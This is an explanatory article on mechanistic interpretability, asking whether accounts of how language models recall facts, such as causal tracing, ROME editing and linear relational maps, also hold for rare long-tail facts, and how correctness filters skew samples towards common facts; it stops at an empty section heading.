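# Do findings about how language models handle common concepts hold for rare ones?

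## What counts as rare, and what counts as the same mechanism

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain what a neural network computes by examining its internal parts. Much of their work concerns large language models, which learn to predict the next piece of text by training on an enormous body of writing and pick up many facts in the process. Researchers have worked out, at least in outline, how some models get from the name of a country to its capital, or how they continue a phrase that has already appeared once in the text. Most of that work used famous names, frequent words and facts the models already got right. It is much less clear whether the explanations also hold for rare words, obscure people and seldom-stated facts.

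Dante's birthplace, Florence, is a well-known fact, used as an example in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2023). The architect of the Donald L. Conner House, a building on the US National Register of Historic Places, is more obscure. In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) asked three models for everything they knew about the house. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the architect, the address and the year of construction. Claude Opus 4.6 made five statements, none of which included these details. GPT-5.4 got both the architect and the location wrong, naming Bruce Goff and Norman, Oklahoma.

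Suppose a researcher finds the parts of a model that give "Florence" as Dante's birthplace. Whether the model uses the same parts to name a little-known architect's birthplace correctly depends on what one means by "rare" and by "the same". Two studies can appear to disagree when they have only measured different things.

### A few common things and very many rare ones

Words, names and topics occur in text very unevenly, a pattern called Zipf's law. The frequency of the *k*-th most common concept is roughly proportional to *k*^(−α), where the exponent α sets how steeply frequency falls with rank. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) measured α at 1.23 across 65,026 concepts in OpenAlex, a catalogue of scholarly work.

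If the most frequent concept occurs a million times, that exponent implies that the tenth occurs about 59,000 times, the hundredth about 3,500, the thousandth about 200, the ten-thousandth 12, and the last on the list about once. The top hundred concepts account for roughly three quarters of all occurrences, but 97 percent of concepts on the list occur fewer than a hundred times each, and 82 percent fewer than ten. Using a single exponent probably overestimates how often the rarest concepts occur, since Smith and colleagues found values near 1 among broad fields and between 3 and 4 among niche topics.

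Pretraining frequency is the number of times an item occurs in the text a model learned from. The long tail is the many words, entities and facts that each appear only a few times in that text. A researcher who uses whatever examples come to mind will mostly choose the most frequent items, which a random draw from all distinct items would almost never select.

### Four kinds of rarity

The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) reports that the field has no agreed definition of long-tail knowledge. The survey's own scheme sorts rare knowledge by the under-represented language, culture, specialist domain or time period it comes from. For a question about mechanisms, it is more useful to sort by the kind of item that is rare.

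What is rare may be a word or, more exactly, a token. Models read text as tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Common English words usually have their own token. Rare names tend to break into many fragments, as Badhe and colleagues describe, so an obscure name need not contain any rare tokens. "Donald", "Conner" and "House" are all made of common tokens, and only their combination is unusual. A familiar word can also produce an unusual token when its spelling is archaic.

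A rare entity is a person, place, organisation or work that few texts mention. *TailNLG* (2026), a benchmark for writing about such entities, contrasts London with Doğan Güzel, a Turkish cartoonist. Güzel is a rare entity, although Turkey and cartooning are both common topics.

A subject and its answer can each be common but rarely appear together. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, gives the example of a famous bridge. Thousands of texts repeat its name, but only a small fraction of them mention the year it opened. In Li's test questions, prominence helped models far more with names than with founding or opening years. Models gave the right name 73 percent of the time for prominent entities and 30 percent for obscure ones. For years, the figures were 47 and 26 percent.

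Rarity is hardest to measure for abstract concepts, because they often have no fixed name to search for. A whole document can involve a legal manoeuvre or a craft technique without using a set term for it. The closest measure comes from Smith and colleagues, who count the scholarly works on a topic. Their counts range from millions to fewer than fifty. They acknowledge that a topic with more papers also contains more separate facts, so the count reflects both how often each fact recurs and how many facts there are.

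### How researchers measure it

An exact count requires the training text, which the developers of the leading commercial models do not release. Counting is hard even with the text. "Buffalo" may be a city, a football team or an animal, and a passage about the team may only call it "the team". To address this, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, built their own training set from English Wikipedia, labelling some 400 million mentions of more than seven million entities. The labels came from hyperlinks, from software that links names to database entries, and from software that works out what a pronoun or a phrase like "the team" refers to. They then used this set to train twelve models with between 170 million and one billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Searching by the labels found more correct passages than plain text search for 66 to 80 percent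 of the entities they tried. Adding every known alias to the plain search did not fix this. In one such version, only 27 percent of the passages returned were about the right entity.

A co-occurrence count is the number of documents or passages that contain both the subject and the answer of a fact. It is used to estimate how many times the text states the fact, but it overcounts. Kandpal and colleagues read one matching document for each of 300 question-and-answer pairs and judged that 33 percent contained enough to answer the question and another 27 percent had something relevant. A count of ten may therefore mean three or four usable statements.

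When the training text is secret, researchers use a proxy for popularity, usually Wikipedia page views. Other proxies are the number of language editions with an article on the entity and the number of claims about it in Wikidata, Wikipedia's companion database. *TailNLG* uses the number of claims to separate London from Güzel. The proxies are not interchangeable. On the 78 questions for which Li had page views, page views correlated with the models' success at 0.77, and the number of language editions added nothing once page views were included.

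Gottesman and colleagues tested how well five measures tracked the accuracy of a one-billion-parameter model on PopQA, a set of questions about entities of widely varying fame. Three were counts of passages that mention the subject, the answer, or both, and two were proxies based on page views of the subject and of the answer. The count of passages that mention both tracked accuracy best, and the same trend appeared in models trained on much broader text than Wikipedia. Kandpal and colleagues had already found that counts of either entity alone did not predict accuracy on questions whose subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents.

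A study that sorts facts by the subject's page views will count the opening year of a famous bridge as common, even if the year itself is rarely mentioned. If a model does treat common and rare facts differently, such a study will make the difference harder to see. The models in this comparison are tiny by present standards, and even for them, frequency alone does not determine which facts they know. Between one saved checkpoint and the next, the largest model learned some facts that had occurred one to ten times and lost others that had occurred more than a thousand times.

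### How recall falls off

Kandpal and colleagues found strong evidence that language models recall facts better when more of their training documents cover them. BLOOM-176B, a large open model from 2022, correctly answered about 25 percent of trivia questions when its training data held around ten relevant documents, and more than 55 percent when it held ten thousand. Human annotators who had the background text did best on the questions about obscure things, which suggests that those questions were not harder in themselves. The researchers also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice. For the second run, they removed the documents relevant to a sample of questions, about 30 percent of the training set. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had lost many documents but barely changed on those that had lost few, because the model had mostly been getting those wrong already.

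Current models do far better, but they are still less accurate on less popular entities. Maharjan and Liu (2026), in *ShadowBench*, tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on multiple-choice questions in April and May 2026. They compared entities in the top and bottom tenths of a popularity score based on page views, reference counts and article length. When the question included the entity's name, accuracy in percent was as follows.

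| Subject area | GPT-5.4, top tenth | GPT-5.4, bottom tenth | Claude Sonnet 4.6, top tenth | Claude Sonnet 4.6, bottom tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | 98 | 89 | 99 | 92 |
| Tennis | 93 | 85 | 93 | 85 |
| Actors | 97 | 78 | 99 | 78 |

These figures overstate how well the models handle rare entities. Random guessing among four options is right a quarter of the time, and even the bottom tenth includes only entities with a Wikipedia article of at least fifteen sentences, which most people and places do not have.

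In June 2026, Giordano and Razniewski asked models to list every fact they knew about an entity, without giving them answer options, and measured what share of a reference list the models recovered. GPT-5.4 recovered 24 percent for entities with fewer than 20 Wikidata statements, 29 percent for those with 20 to 49, and 39 percent for those with 50 or more. Across the same groups, DeepSeek V3.2 rose from 26 to 28 to 36 percent, while Llama 4 Scout stayed between 6 and 8 percent. The reference texts supported 75 to 79 percent of GPT-5.4's statements in every group, so with obscure entities it mainly left out more of the reference facts. The prompt may have caused some of these omissions, because it told models that less popular subjects might yield only five or ten facts.

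Wang and Song (2026), in *When the Text Is Silent*, found that three newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, recognised 93 to 99 percent of 995 of the most-viewed people on Wikipedia, which leaves little room for improvement on famous people. Their sample included no obscure people. Even a rise in accuracy with fame could come from quite different internal mechanisms.

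### Circuits, features and activation patching

A language model passes its tokens through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has an activation, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers that the layer's components read and add to. Attention heads move information between token positions. Feed-forward layers, which consist of many simple units called neurons, transform the information at each position. Each component's behavior depends on its weights, which are parameters set during training.

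A circuit is a subset of these components, together with the connections between them, that is enough to produce a given behaviour. To test a proposed circuit, researchers disable everything outside it, usually by replacing the other components' outputs with an average or with values from an unrelated input. The circuit's faithfulness is how closely this reduced model reproduces the full model's behaviour. Researchers measure faithfulness on a particular set of prompts. If those prompts asked for the birthplaces of famous poets, a high score shows that the circuit is enough for famous poets, but it would take another experiment to show whether it is enough for obscure ones.

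A feature is a direction in a model's activations that represents one concept. An activation can be pictured as an arrow in a space of several thousand dimensions. If the arrow extends further along some direction whenever the text is about Italy, that direction is a candidate feature for Italy. Models have many more concepts to represent than they have dimensions, so features overlap, which researchers call superposition. One way to find features is with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to express each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Other work studies how a model gets from one feature to another, and approximates the step from a subject to its answer with a single linear map.

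Activation patching is a way to find out what an activation causes. Run the model on "Dante's birthplace is the city of" and save its activations. Then run it on "Mozart's birthplace is the city of", and at one chosen place swap in the activation from the Dante run. If the model now leans towards Florence instead of Salzburg, that place carries information that matters for the answer. The effect is usually expressed as a share of the possible change:

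(patched run − Mozart run) / (Dante run − Mozart run)

where each term is the probability of "Florence", or a related score. If "Florence" has probability 0.80 in the Dante run and 0.02 in the Mozart run, a patch that lifts it to 0.41 has restored half the gap.

The arithmetic is unreliable for obscure facts. If the right answer has probability 0.04 in one run and 0.02 in the other, a stray change of 0.01 also counts as half the gap. Keeping only the facts that the model answers correctly and with confidence would reduce this problem, but it would bias the method towards common facts even before anyone chose examples. For BLOOM-176B, a filter for correct answers would keep about a quarter of the trivia questions with ten relevant training documents and more than half of those with ten thousand.

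### Three hypotheses

A circuit might reproduce a model's answers for famous poets but fail for obscure ones, even though the full model gets both right. This failure has three possible explanations.

The shared-mechanism hypothesis holds that the same computation handles common and rare items, though perhaps less reliably for rare ones. If so, disabling the circuit should damage recall of both, and patching an activation at the same place should have the same kind of effect on both. Performance should decline gradually as items become rarer, without a break. Smith and colleagues propose a quantitative version of this hypothesis. Each concept has a signal that grows with its frequency in the training data. Overlap between features creates interference, which shrinks as models get larger, and recall succeeds when the signal exceeds the interference. This account motivates the S-shaped curve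 they fitted to their data but does not strictly imply it. The curve uses only a model's size and a topic's frequency, and it accounts for 60 percent of the variation in how accurately 16 models cited scholarly works, which is a good fit for so simple a formula. The fit does not show that the mechanism is shared, because a model in which one mechanism gradually took over from another could produce the same curve.

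Under the separate-mechanism hypothesis, a model handles rare items with a different computation from the one it uses for common items. For example, it might recall Dante's birthplace from a stored association but infer an obscure poet's from the language of the surname. Good evidence for this would be a dissociation in both directions, where disabling one set of components ruins recall of common facts but spares rare ones, and disabling another set does the opposite. Losing only the rare facts would be weak evidence, because recall of rare facts is less robust to begin with. Almost any damage to the model may disrupt it first, even if the damaged part had no special role in rare facts.

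The remaining possibility is that the structure for rare items exists but current tools do not detect it. If so, a larger dictionary, more example sentences or a more sensitive score should reveal it without any change in the model's behaviour. This hypothesis is the easiest to misuse, because any failure to find structure can be attributed to the tool. It becomes credible when a better tool finds the structure.

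All three hypotheses assume that the model has the fact. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) found that leading models store most long-tail facts but often fail to retrieve them when asked, so a wrong answer does not prove that the model lacks the fact. Different hypotheses could also hold for different kinds of rarity. For example, a model could treat rare entities just as it treats common ones and still have a special mechanism for rare tokens.

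### What "distributed" can mean

A computation is localized when a few identifiable components carry it out and distributed when many do. Which term applies depends on what one counts as a component.

The units of a mechanism may be neurons or directions in activation space, and the choice determines whether a feature counts as distributed or localized. A feature is generally a mixture of many neurons, so deleting any one of them changes almost nothing. It is also a single direction, and a researcher who knows that direction can erase the feature in one operation.

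The parts of a mechanism may be directions in the weights. A layer's weight matrix *W* can be written as a sum of simple pieces, *W* = Σ σᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ. Each piece responds to one input direction, vᵢ, and writes to one output direction, uᵢ, with strength σᵢ. The model may use a few strong pieces for one fact and hundreds of weak ones for another in the same layer. Comparing only which layers are involved would miss this difference.

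Another issue may be whether the components also serve other tasks. Four attention heads could be enough to retrieve an obscure fact while also taking part in translation, arithmetic and the recall of every famous fact. The computation is localized in the sense that it uses few components, but none of them is dedicated to that fact. Some researchers would call this distributed too, though "not dedicated" would be clearer. Researchers can test for it by disabling the heads and checking whether the model gets worse at other tasks.

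The right experiment differs from case to case. If deleting neurons one at a time doesn't change what a model produces about the Conner House, that rules out only a single indispensable neuron. It doesn't show that the fact has no particular location.

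## The standard account of fact recall and the facts it was tested on

The standard account of where a model stores a fact comes from two papers published in 2022 and 2023. As the model processes a subject's name, its early and middle feed-forward layers (also called multilayer perceptron, or MLP, layers) add information about the subject to the activation at the name's last token. Attention heads in later layers then pick out the requested detail and carry it to the end of the prompt, where the model produces the answer. Later research has kept this outline but changed many of the details. The recall experiments in both papers used only facts that the models already got right.

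### Causal tracing

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) examines which activations matter when GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers, completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". It uses causal tracing, a form of activation patching that damages the subject's name instead of swapping in another subject.

It takes three runs. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt normally and the researchers save every activation. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the tokens of the subject's name, so the model loses track of which subject it is and usually answers wrongly. The last run has the same noise, but at one chosen token and layer the researchers put the clean activation back and let the model continue from there. They then compare the probability of the right answer across the runs:

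total effect = P(clean) − P(corrupted)

indirect effect = P(restored) − P(corrupted)

Across 1,000 facts, the right answer had an average probability of 27.0 percent in the clean run and 8.5 percent in the corrupted run, a gap of about 18.5 points. Restoring a single activation at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points on average, nearly half the gap. Meng and colleagues called this region the early site. They also found a late site in the last layers at the final token of the prompt, which was expected because the model is about to produce its answer there.

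To find out whether feed-forward or attention layers were responsible, they restored the outputs of one type at a time, across ten neighbouring layers. At the early site, feed-forward outputs recovered 6.6 points and attention outputs 1.6, while attention mattered more at the late site. When they froze the feed-forward layers at their corrupted values, restoring activations in the lowest layers no longer had any effect. This suggests that those activations only help once feed-forward layers further up have processed them. Meng and colleagues concluded that middle feed-forward layers look up what the model has learned about the subject, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt.

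Individual facts did not always fit the standard account. For the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, the decisive token was "Mitsubishi", not "Electric". For Madame de Montesson's place of death, the model seemed to rely mainly on the title "Madame". In one low-confidence example, no part of the subject's name was decisive, and the model apparently predicted that a musician played the piano because the prompt contained the word "performing". Recall of obscure subjects could plausibly resemble this last case more than the Space Needle example.

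### Editing a fact with ROME

If a feed-forward layer holds a fact, an edit to that layer should be able to change the fact. Meng and colleagues built Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) to make such edits. ROME treats one of the layer's weight matrices, *W*, as a memory that maps keys to values. The key *k* identifies a subject, and the value *v* = *Wk* encodes what the model associates with that subject.

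To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME computes a key *k*\* by averaging the layer's internal activation at the last token of "Space Needle" over several short contexts. It then searches for a value *v*\* that makes the model answer "Paris", and changes the matrix as follows:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

Multiplying Ŵ by *k*\* gives exactly *v*\*, so the layer now stores the new association. The matrix *C* summarises the keys that occur in ordinary Wikipedia text, and including it means the edit disturbs other memories only slightly. The added term is called "rank one" because it has one input direction and one output direction.

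Meng and colleagues compiled CounterFact, a test set of 21,919 records that each pair a true fact with a false replacement. They used ROME to edit GPT-2 XL on 7,500 of them. Afterwards the model gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one in practically every case, and in 96 percent of reworded prompts. For related subjects that the edit should have left alone, the true answer was more probable 75 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent before editing. When they used ordinary fine-tuning of a single layer instead, this fell to 40 percent. ROME worked best at the last token of the subject's name in the middle layers, where causal tracing had also found its early site, and Meng and colleagues took the match as confirmation.

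But the edits did not depend on the model recalling the original fact. In 22 percent of the test records, the unedited model already gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one. After editing with ROME, the false answer led by an average of 98 percentage points across the whole set, so the method must also have worked on nearly all of those records. Such an edit can show that a layer is able to store a fact, even if the model never stored that fact there.

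### From the subject to the answer

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied how information moves between tokens in GPT-2 XL and the six-billion-parameter GPT-J. They stopped the last token of the prompt from attending to chosen earlier tokens across several consecutive layers at a time. Blocking the subject's tokens in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the answer by up to 60 percent. Blocking the remaining words, which express the relation ("is owned by", for example), cut it by 35 to 45 percent, and did so in earlier layers. The last token therefore receives information about the relation before it receives information about the subject.

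Geva and colleagues also looked at what the subject's activation contains, by converting it into a ranking of tokens from the model's vocabulary. For "Iron Man", the top tokens in GPT-2 XL included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". Over many subjects, they counted how many of the 50 highest-ranked tokens also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. The share rose through the layers to nearly 50 percent, a process they call enrichment. Switching off ten consecutive early feed-forward layers lowered the share by about 88 percent, whereas switching off attention lowered it by less than 30 percent.

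The measure would be hard to apply to obscure subjects. Someone with only a few lines on Wikipedia has a short list of reference words, so the score could be low even if the model had a rich representation of that person.

In the final step, attention extracts the answer. In 68 percent of queries, the top word in at least one attention layer's contribution to the last token matched the model's output, compared with 31 percent for feed-forward layers. Just before extraction, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average among the words in the subject's activation, so the attention layers were selecting it from many candidates. For 30 percent of these extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39 percent in GPT-J, Geva and colleagues found an attention head whose own weights linked the subject to the answer. This finding differs from Meng and colleagues' account, in which feed-forward layers store the facts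 and attention only copies them.

### What later work changed

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether causal tracing shows where to edit a model. The researchers took 652 facts that GPT-J knew, edited each one at several layers, and compared the success of each edit with the tracing effect for the same fact at the same layer. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variation in ROME's success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 percent.

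Hase and colleagues found that ROME's average success score was above 96 percent at every layer they tried except the last, although tracing located many of the facts in layers other than the one edited. The result was the same for the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers. They also tried erasing facts, strengthening them, and making the model give the right answer when noise was added to the subject of the prompt. Across all these tasks and four editing methods, tracing explained at most a further 3.2 percent of the variation in success.

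Hase and colleagues credit tracing with revealing the importance of the subject's last token. But they argue that finding where the model carries information during a run is different from finding where an edit can override the output. Each layer adds to a running total, so a strong enough change at one layer can outweigh what several others contribute. Successfully editing an obscure fact would therefore reveal little about how the model had been recalling it.

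Tracing was also unstable at the level of single layers. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris traced to layer 12, 16 or 20 depending on the prompt's wording, though results tended to fall in a similar region. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) traced how individual facts enter the subject's activation, and found that different layers can do the same work and need not be next to each other. If so, disabling one layer may change nothing even when that layer normally contributes to recall. The survey of earlier research in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) describes recall as the sum of several mechanisms that each make the answer more likely.

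How much each component contributes to fact recall varies with the type of model. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirmed the role of early feed-forward layers in GPT-type models, but found that models based on Alibaba's Qwen rely more on attention. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) found both the early and late sites in every language model it tested. In LLaVA-type vision-language models, which developers build on such language models, only the late site was active.

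*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found the same two sites in models that fill in missing words instead of writing from left to right. It also noted that localization tends to be sharper for facts the model is confident about, which is the most relevant of these findings for rare facts. Models are usually less confident about rare facts, so localization would probably be less sharp for them even if the mechanism were the same.

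### How the researchers chose their facts

CounterFact takes its facts from ParaRel, an earlier collection of facts and hand-written sentence templates. CounterFact covers 20,391 subjects but only 749 different answers, so each answer appears in about 29 records on average. Obscure subjects therefore usually have fairly common answers, such as a country, a language or a large company, and few facts have both a rare subject and a rare answer.

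The tracing and recall experiments then kept only the records that the model completed correctly, although the exact test differed.

| Study | Model | Condition for keeping a fact | Facts used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues | GPT-2 XL | Generated text names the right answer before any other capitalised word | 1,000 |
| Geva and colleagues | GPT-2 XL | Next token is the right answer or its beginning | 1,209 |
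| Geva and colleagues | GPT-J | Same | 1,199 |
| Hase and colleagues | GPT-J | Right answer appears within 36 generated tokens | 652 |

GPT-J passed the last of these tests on 32.6 percent of the records, so the filter discarded about two thirds. When Meng and colleagues moved on to GPT-J and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, they reused the facts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly and dropped any that the larger model completed differently. The comparison therefore left out facts that only the larger models completed correctly.

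CounterFact is still in use. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) applies it to newer models, including Qwen3 and Mixtral. The paper's strictest test uses 256 cases in which the answer is a single token. Tokenizers tend to split rare names into several tokens, so this condition also removes rare answers.

Neither Meng and colleagues nor Geva and colleagues divided their main results by the popularity of the subject. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, later looked up Wikipedia page views for the 1,209 facts that GPT-2 XL recalled correctly. They list 61 facts with a popularity score of 100 or less, 304 between 100 and 1,000, 379 between 1,000 and 10,000, and 437 above 10,000. About 69 percent of the facts with a score were above 1,000.

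A random sample of facts would look very different. For *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023), researchers sampled facts at random from Wikidata. They expected most of these to concern obscure entities, so they collected a separate set about popular ones. Saynova and colleagues scored only the known facts, so it is unclear how much of the skew comes from that filter and how much from ParaRel's choice of subjects.

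### How a filter for correct answers changes a sample

In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025), LLaMA-3-8B, an open model from 2024, answered 52 percent of questions correctly in the most popular of three groups and 5 percent in the least popular. At those rates, a researcher who starts with 1,000 facts about popular subjects and 1,000 about obscure ones, and keeps only those the model answers correctly, is left with 520 popular facts and 50 obscure ones. The share of popular facts rises from 50 to 91 percent. To end up with equal numbers, the researcher would have to start with 10,400 obscure facts.

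Averaging then hides whether the few remaining obscure facts use the same mechanism as the popular ones. Suppose noise lowers the probability of each popular answer by 20 points, and restoring one activation at the early site recovers 10 of them. If the obscure facts use a separate mechanism and recover nothing there, the average recovery over all 570 facts is 9.1 points. If they use the same mechanism, they also recover half of their drop. But if that drop is only 4 points because the model is less confident about them, the average is 9.3, almost the same.

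Saynova and colleagues showed a similar problem with real prompts. They built separate sets of examples in which GPT-2 XL probably recalled a fact, relied on a shortcut such as the sound of a name, or guessed. Only the recall examples produced a clear peak in the middle feed-forward layers at the end of the subject's name. They then mixed 330 recall examples with 340 shortcuts and 330 guesses. The mixture produced much the same peak, although two thirds of its examples did not produce a clear one on their own. The peak appeared even though they had adjusted for differences in probability by measuring each effect as a share of the gap.

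An example counted as recall only if its subject had a popularity score above 1,000. The examples of guessing used less popular subjects, and the examples of shortcuts used invented names. None of the sets allowed for an obscure fact that the model had memorised, so comparing them does not show whether the model recalls common and rare facts differently.

The filter is less severe for stronger models. At GPT-5.4's accuracy on Maharjan and Liu's multiple-choice questions about actors, it would keep 970 popular facts and 780 obscure ones, so 55 percent of the sample would be popular facts. But outside researchers cannot inspect GPT-5.4's activations, and the standard account came from studies of much weaker models.

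### Is the filter justified?

Researchers have a good reason to drop the facts a model gets wrong. Hase and colleagues did so "to ensure that there is knowledge to localize". If GPT-J has never learned where a minor composer was born, it has no recall process to trace, and the total effect will be too small for useful comparisons. For the experiments on erasing facts, Hase and colleagues also required a probability of at least 2 percent for the right answer, which reduced their sample from 652 to 489.

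This defence works for the remaining facts, provided the model recalled them. Saynova and colleagues found that GPT-2 XL could have reached 510 of its 1,209 correct answers by a shortcut. In 335 cases the wording of the prompt favoured the answer, in 155 the person's name did, and in 20 both did. For example, the model correctly gives Italy as the country of Giuseppe Angeli, but it could have guessed this from the name alone. A few prompts were also faulty. Eight contained the word "not", so "medicine", for example, counted as correct after "The expertise of medical association is not in the field of".

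These checks show only that a shortcut was available, so the model may still have recalled the fact. Shortcuts were nearly as common for popular subjects as for obscure ones. The checks flagged 41 percent of the facts with a popularity score above 1,000 (338 of 816) and 47 percent of those below it (172 of 365).

The defence does not cover the facts that the filter removes. The model never learned some of them, but it may have stored others and failed to produce them, as Calderon and colleagues found for many long-tail facts in leading models. An experiment on correct answers cannot show how the model processes either group.

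Researchers could keep the filter and still learn about rare facts by reporting results separately for each level of popularity. The known CounterFact facts would already allow a small comparison, since removing the flagged cases leaves 193 facts about less popular subjects and 478 about more popular ones. Researchers would have to match the two groups on the model's confidence. Saynova and colleagues also suspect that some of the 193 involve shortcuts that their checks missed.

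*How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?* (2025) compared facts by frequency, using circuits instead of causal tracing. It tested circuits identified from facts of one frequency on facts of another. Circuits from high-frequency facts did relatively poorly on low-frequency facts, but circuits from low-frequency facts did about as well as the high-frequency circuits on high-frequency facts. The researchers attribute this to how well the model represents facts of each frequency, rather than to an inherent difference in what the circuits can do. That fits the shared-mechanism hypothesis. But it also means that a circuit's good score on common facts can overstate how well it accounts for rare ones, and the usual filter leaves mostly common facts to test.

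## Linear maps for factual relations and how often the facts were seen

In the standard account of fact recall, later layers extract the answer from the subject's activation. This computation is long and non-linear, but for some relations a single linear map can replace it and still produce the full model's answer. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, found that these maps work best for relations whose subjects and answers often appear together in the training text. Their study links frequency to a model's internal structure, whereas most earlier work linked it only to accuracy.

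### One linear map per relation

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, built such maps for 47 relations, including country to capital and musician to instrument. They called them linear relational embeddings (LREs). For example, GPT-J completes the prompt "Miles Davis plays the" with "trumpet". Let *s* be the activation at the last token of "Miles Davis" in a middle layer, and let *o* be the final-layer activation at the end of the prompt, from which the model produces "trumpet". Then *o* = *F*(*s*, *c*), where *c* is the rest of the prompt and *F* is everything the model does between those two points.

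*F* is complicated, but close to any one subject *s*₀ it behaves roughly like a straight line:

F(s, c) ≈ F(s₀, c) + W(s − s₀) = Ws + b, where b = F(s₀, c) − Ws₀

*W* is the Jacobian of *F*, the matrix of rates at which each number in *o* changes with each number in *s*. In one dimension, it is the slope of a curve. If a curve has height 5 and slope 3 at *s*₀ = 2, then *b* is 5 − 3 × 2 = −1, and the linear estimate at *s* = 2.1 is 3 × 2.1 − 1 = 5.3.

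A line that fits one subject may not fit the others, so Hernandez and colleagues calculated *W* and *b* at eight subjects from the same relation and averaged them. For each subject, they put the other seven pairs into the prompt as examples. The averaged *W* underestimated how strongly *o* responds to *s*, so they multiplied this average by a constant, β.

One of the two scores for the maps, faithfulness, is the share of new subjects for which the map's top token matches the model's own. On GPT-J, setting β to 2.25 raised average faithfulness from 43 to 59 percent.

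The causality score comes from running the map backwards. To make the model answer that Miles Davis plays the guitar, the researchers take the final activation *o*′ for a guitarist such as Cat Stevens and calculate

Δs = W⁻¹(o′ − o)

They add Δ*s* to Davis's activation and let the model continue. The edit succeeds if "guitar" becomes the top answer. They invert only the matrix's strong directions, because inverting the weak ones would magnify their noise. Both scores depend only on the first token of an answer.

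Almost half of the relations had a faithfulness above 60 percent. For the relation between a company and its chief executive, no linear method exceeded 6 percent, although GPT-J named dozens of chief executives correctly. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that the set of possible answers, people's names, may be too large for the model to encode linearly at a single layer. They tested the maps only on facts the model got right, which left 4,652 of the 9,696 factual pairs.

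Causality was higher than faithfulness for almost every relation, so an edit can work even where the map does not reproduce the model's answers. Similarly, ROME can overwrite a fact at a layer where the model never stored it. A high causality score is good evidence that the map's directions influence the answer, but weaker evidence that the model's own computation is linear.

### Counting pairs during training

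Merullo and colleagues used 25 factual relations from this dataset, with 10,488 different subjects and answers. They left out the relation between landmarks and continents because 74 percent of its answers were Antarctica. They fitted linear maps in GPT-J, OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B. The Allen Institute for AI, which developed the two OLMo models, publishes their training data and intermediate checkpoints.

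They tested OLMo at eight checkpoints, from 41 billion to 2 trillion training tokens. For each checkpoint, they counted how often each subject and its answer had appeared in the same training sequence, the stretch of text a model reads at one time. The search took about a day on 900 processors. They could not reconstruct GPT-J's training sequences, so for that model they counted how often the pair appeared in the same document. On OLMo, counts from the two methods correlated at 0.99, though the document counts were slightly higher.

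Unlike Hernandez and colleagues, they did not require the model to answer the eight fitting examples correctly. Maps fitted to examples the model got wrong worked about as well as maps fitted to ones it got right. Dropping the requirement let them use the same examples at every checkpoint, including early ones, when the model had learned few of the facts. It also removed one of the filters that favour common facts.

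They relied mainly on causality, because a half-trained model that predicts the same token for every subject can trivially get a high faithfulness score. In a later experiment they added a "hard" causality score, which counts only edits that make the new answer the model's top prediction, so their ordinary causality score appears to be more lenient.

### The frequency thresholds

A relation's average count of subject-answer co-occurrences correlated with its causality score at 0.82. The correlation was weaker for counts of the subjects alone (0.66) and of the answers alone (0.59). Merullo and colleagues regard a causality score above 0.9 as nearly perfectly linear. Relations reached that level on average once their subject-answer pairs had appeared together about 1,000 times in OLMo-7B, 2,000 times in GPT-J and 4,000 times in OLMo-1B.

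It made little difference when in training a relation passed the threshold. A relation that had passed it after 41 billion tokens very probably had a good linear map by then. Larger models may need less exposure, but Merullo and colleagues caution that three models are too few to tell. GPT-J also differs from the OLMo models in its training data and in how the researchers counted its pairs.

Most concepts in the long tail fall far below these thresholds. Smith and colleagues fitted a curve to the frequencies of 65,026 scholarly concepts. On that curve, if the most common concept occurs a million times, fewer than 300 occur at least a thousand times. A subject and an answer cannot appear together in more documents than the rarer of the two appears in.

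The paper's abstract and conclusion state its main finding differently. According to the abstract, a linear representation forms "consistently (but not exclusively)" above the threshold, so a high count is sufficient, but rarer relations can also have linear maps. The conclusion says that frequencies below a certain threshold "will not yield LREs", which would make a high count necessary. The results support the abstract's version better, because causality rises with frequency across the whole range, and even a relation far below the threshold can have a map that works part of the time.

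### Stars and their constellations

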